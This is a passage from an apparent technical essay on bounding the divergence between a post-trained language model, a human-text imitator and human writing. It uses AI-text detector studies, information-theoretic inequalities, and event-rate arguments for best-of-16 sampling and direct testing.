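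Base models are closer than instruction-tuned models to the imitator I, since developers have trained them only to predict text. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify base models' output as human, but not the output of the instruction-tuned versions. They attribute this to current detectors tracking traces of instruction tuning and local context, so a detector built for base models might do much better. The result therefore barely constrains TV(I,H), and it doesn't establish that the imitation gap is small or that post-training creates most of the distance.

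Other comparisons are mixed. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports that detection on instruction-following tasks tended to improve as a model went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that training-free detectors did much worse when OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct received instructions than when it continued a text. That experiment compares two ways of prompting one post-trained model, so it doesn't contradict the difference between base and post-trained models, but it shows that a low detection rate may reflect a weak detection method.

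All of these bounds depend on a fair comparison. If the human and model texts differ in topic, length or formatting, a detector can tell them apart without detecting any difference in the writing itself. The choice of human authors also matters. A company whose demonstrators write in the style of an AI assistant has a different H from one that imitates bloggers and novelists, and Epoch AI's results apply only to the second case.

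### From paragraphs to documents

TV can't fall as a text gets longer, because a detector can always ignore the extra material. If the TV for a passage is 0.987, the TV for any document that contains it is therefore at least 0.987. Small differences also accumulate. If the TV for one tweet is 0.4 and the tweets are independent, a bound based on the Hellinger distance gives a TV of at least 0.98 for 50 tweets. Paragraphs of one document are not independent, so TV could grow more slowly as paragraphs are added.

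A chain of TV bounds is useless for gaps this large, even if every inequality in it is exact. For passages like Epoch AI's, TV(P,I) + TV(I,H) must be at least 0.987, so at least one of the two distances must be at least 0.49. The resulting upper limit on any event's probability would be at least 98.7 percentage points above the human rate.

Detection also gives a lower bound on KL(P‖H). If the policy's text triggers the detector 99.3% of the time and human text at most 0.6% of the time, then by the data-processing inequality KL(P‖H) is at least about 5 nats per passage. This is an inference from Epoch AI's results, not a figure it published. There is no matching upper bound, because an event that never appears in a sample of human text could be arbitrarily rare in human writing.

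### Which bounds are informative at these sizes

For an optimization gap of 6.76 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, and Bretagnolle–Huber bounds the total variation distance by 0.9994. The Rényi bound at order 2 is 13.5 nats plus D_2(I‖H), which nobody can measure. The reward guarantee allows a shortfall of λ·KL(H‖I). With λ = 0.05 and the 800-nat upper bound on KL(H‖I), the allowed shortfall is 40, so the guarantee is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

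Bounds on a particular event A work better, because they can use the imitator's own rate of A and don't require any knowledge of H. If a million replies from the imitator contain no instance of A, I(A) is below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. A policy with a KL(P‖I) of 6.76 nats could still do A in up to 59% of its replies, whereas best-of-16 sampling could do it in at most 0.005%.

If the company can recognize an event A, testing the policy directly is better still. If A never appears in a million of the policy's replies, P(A) is at most 3 in a million, whatever the two gaps are. But this limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. The best-of-16 cap of 16·I(A) holds for every prompt, and it also covers events that nobody thought to check.
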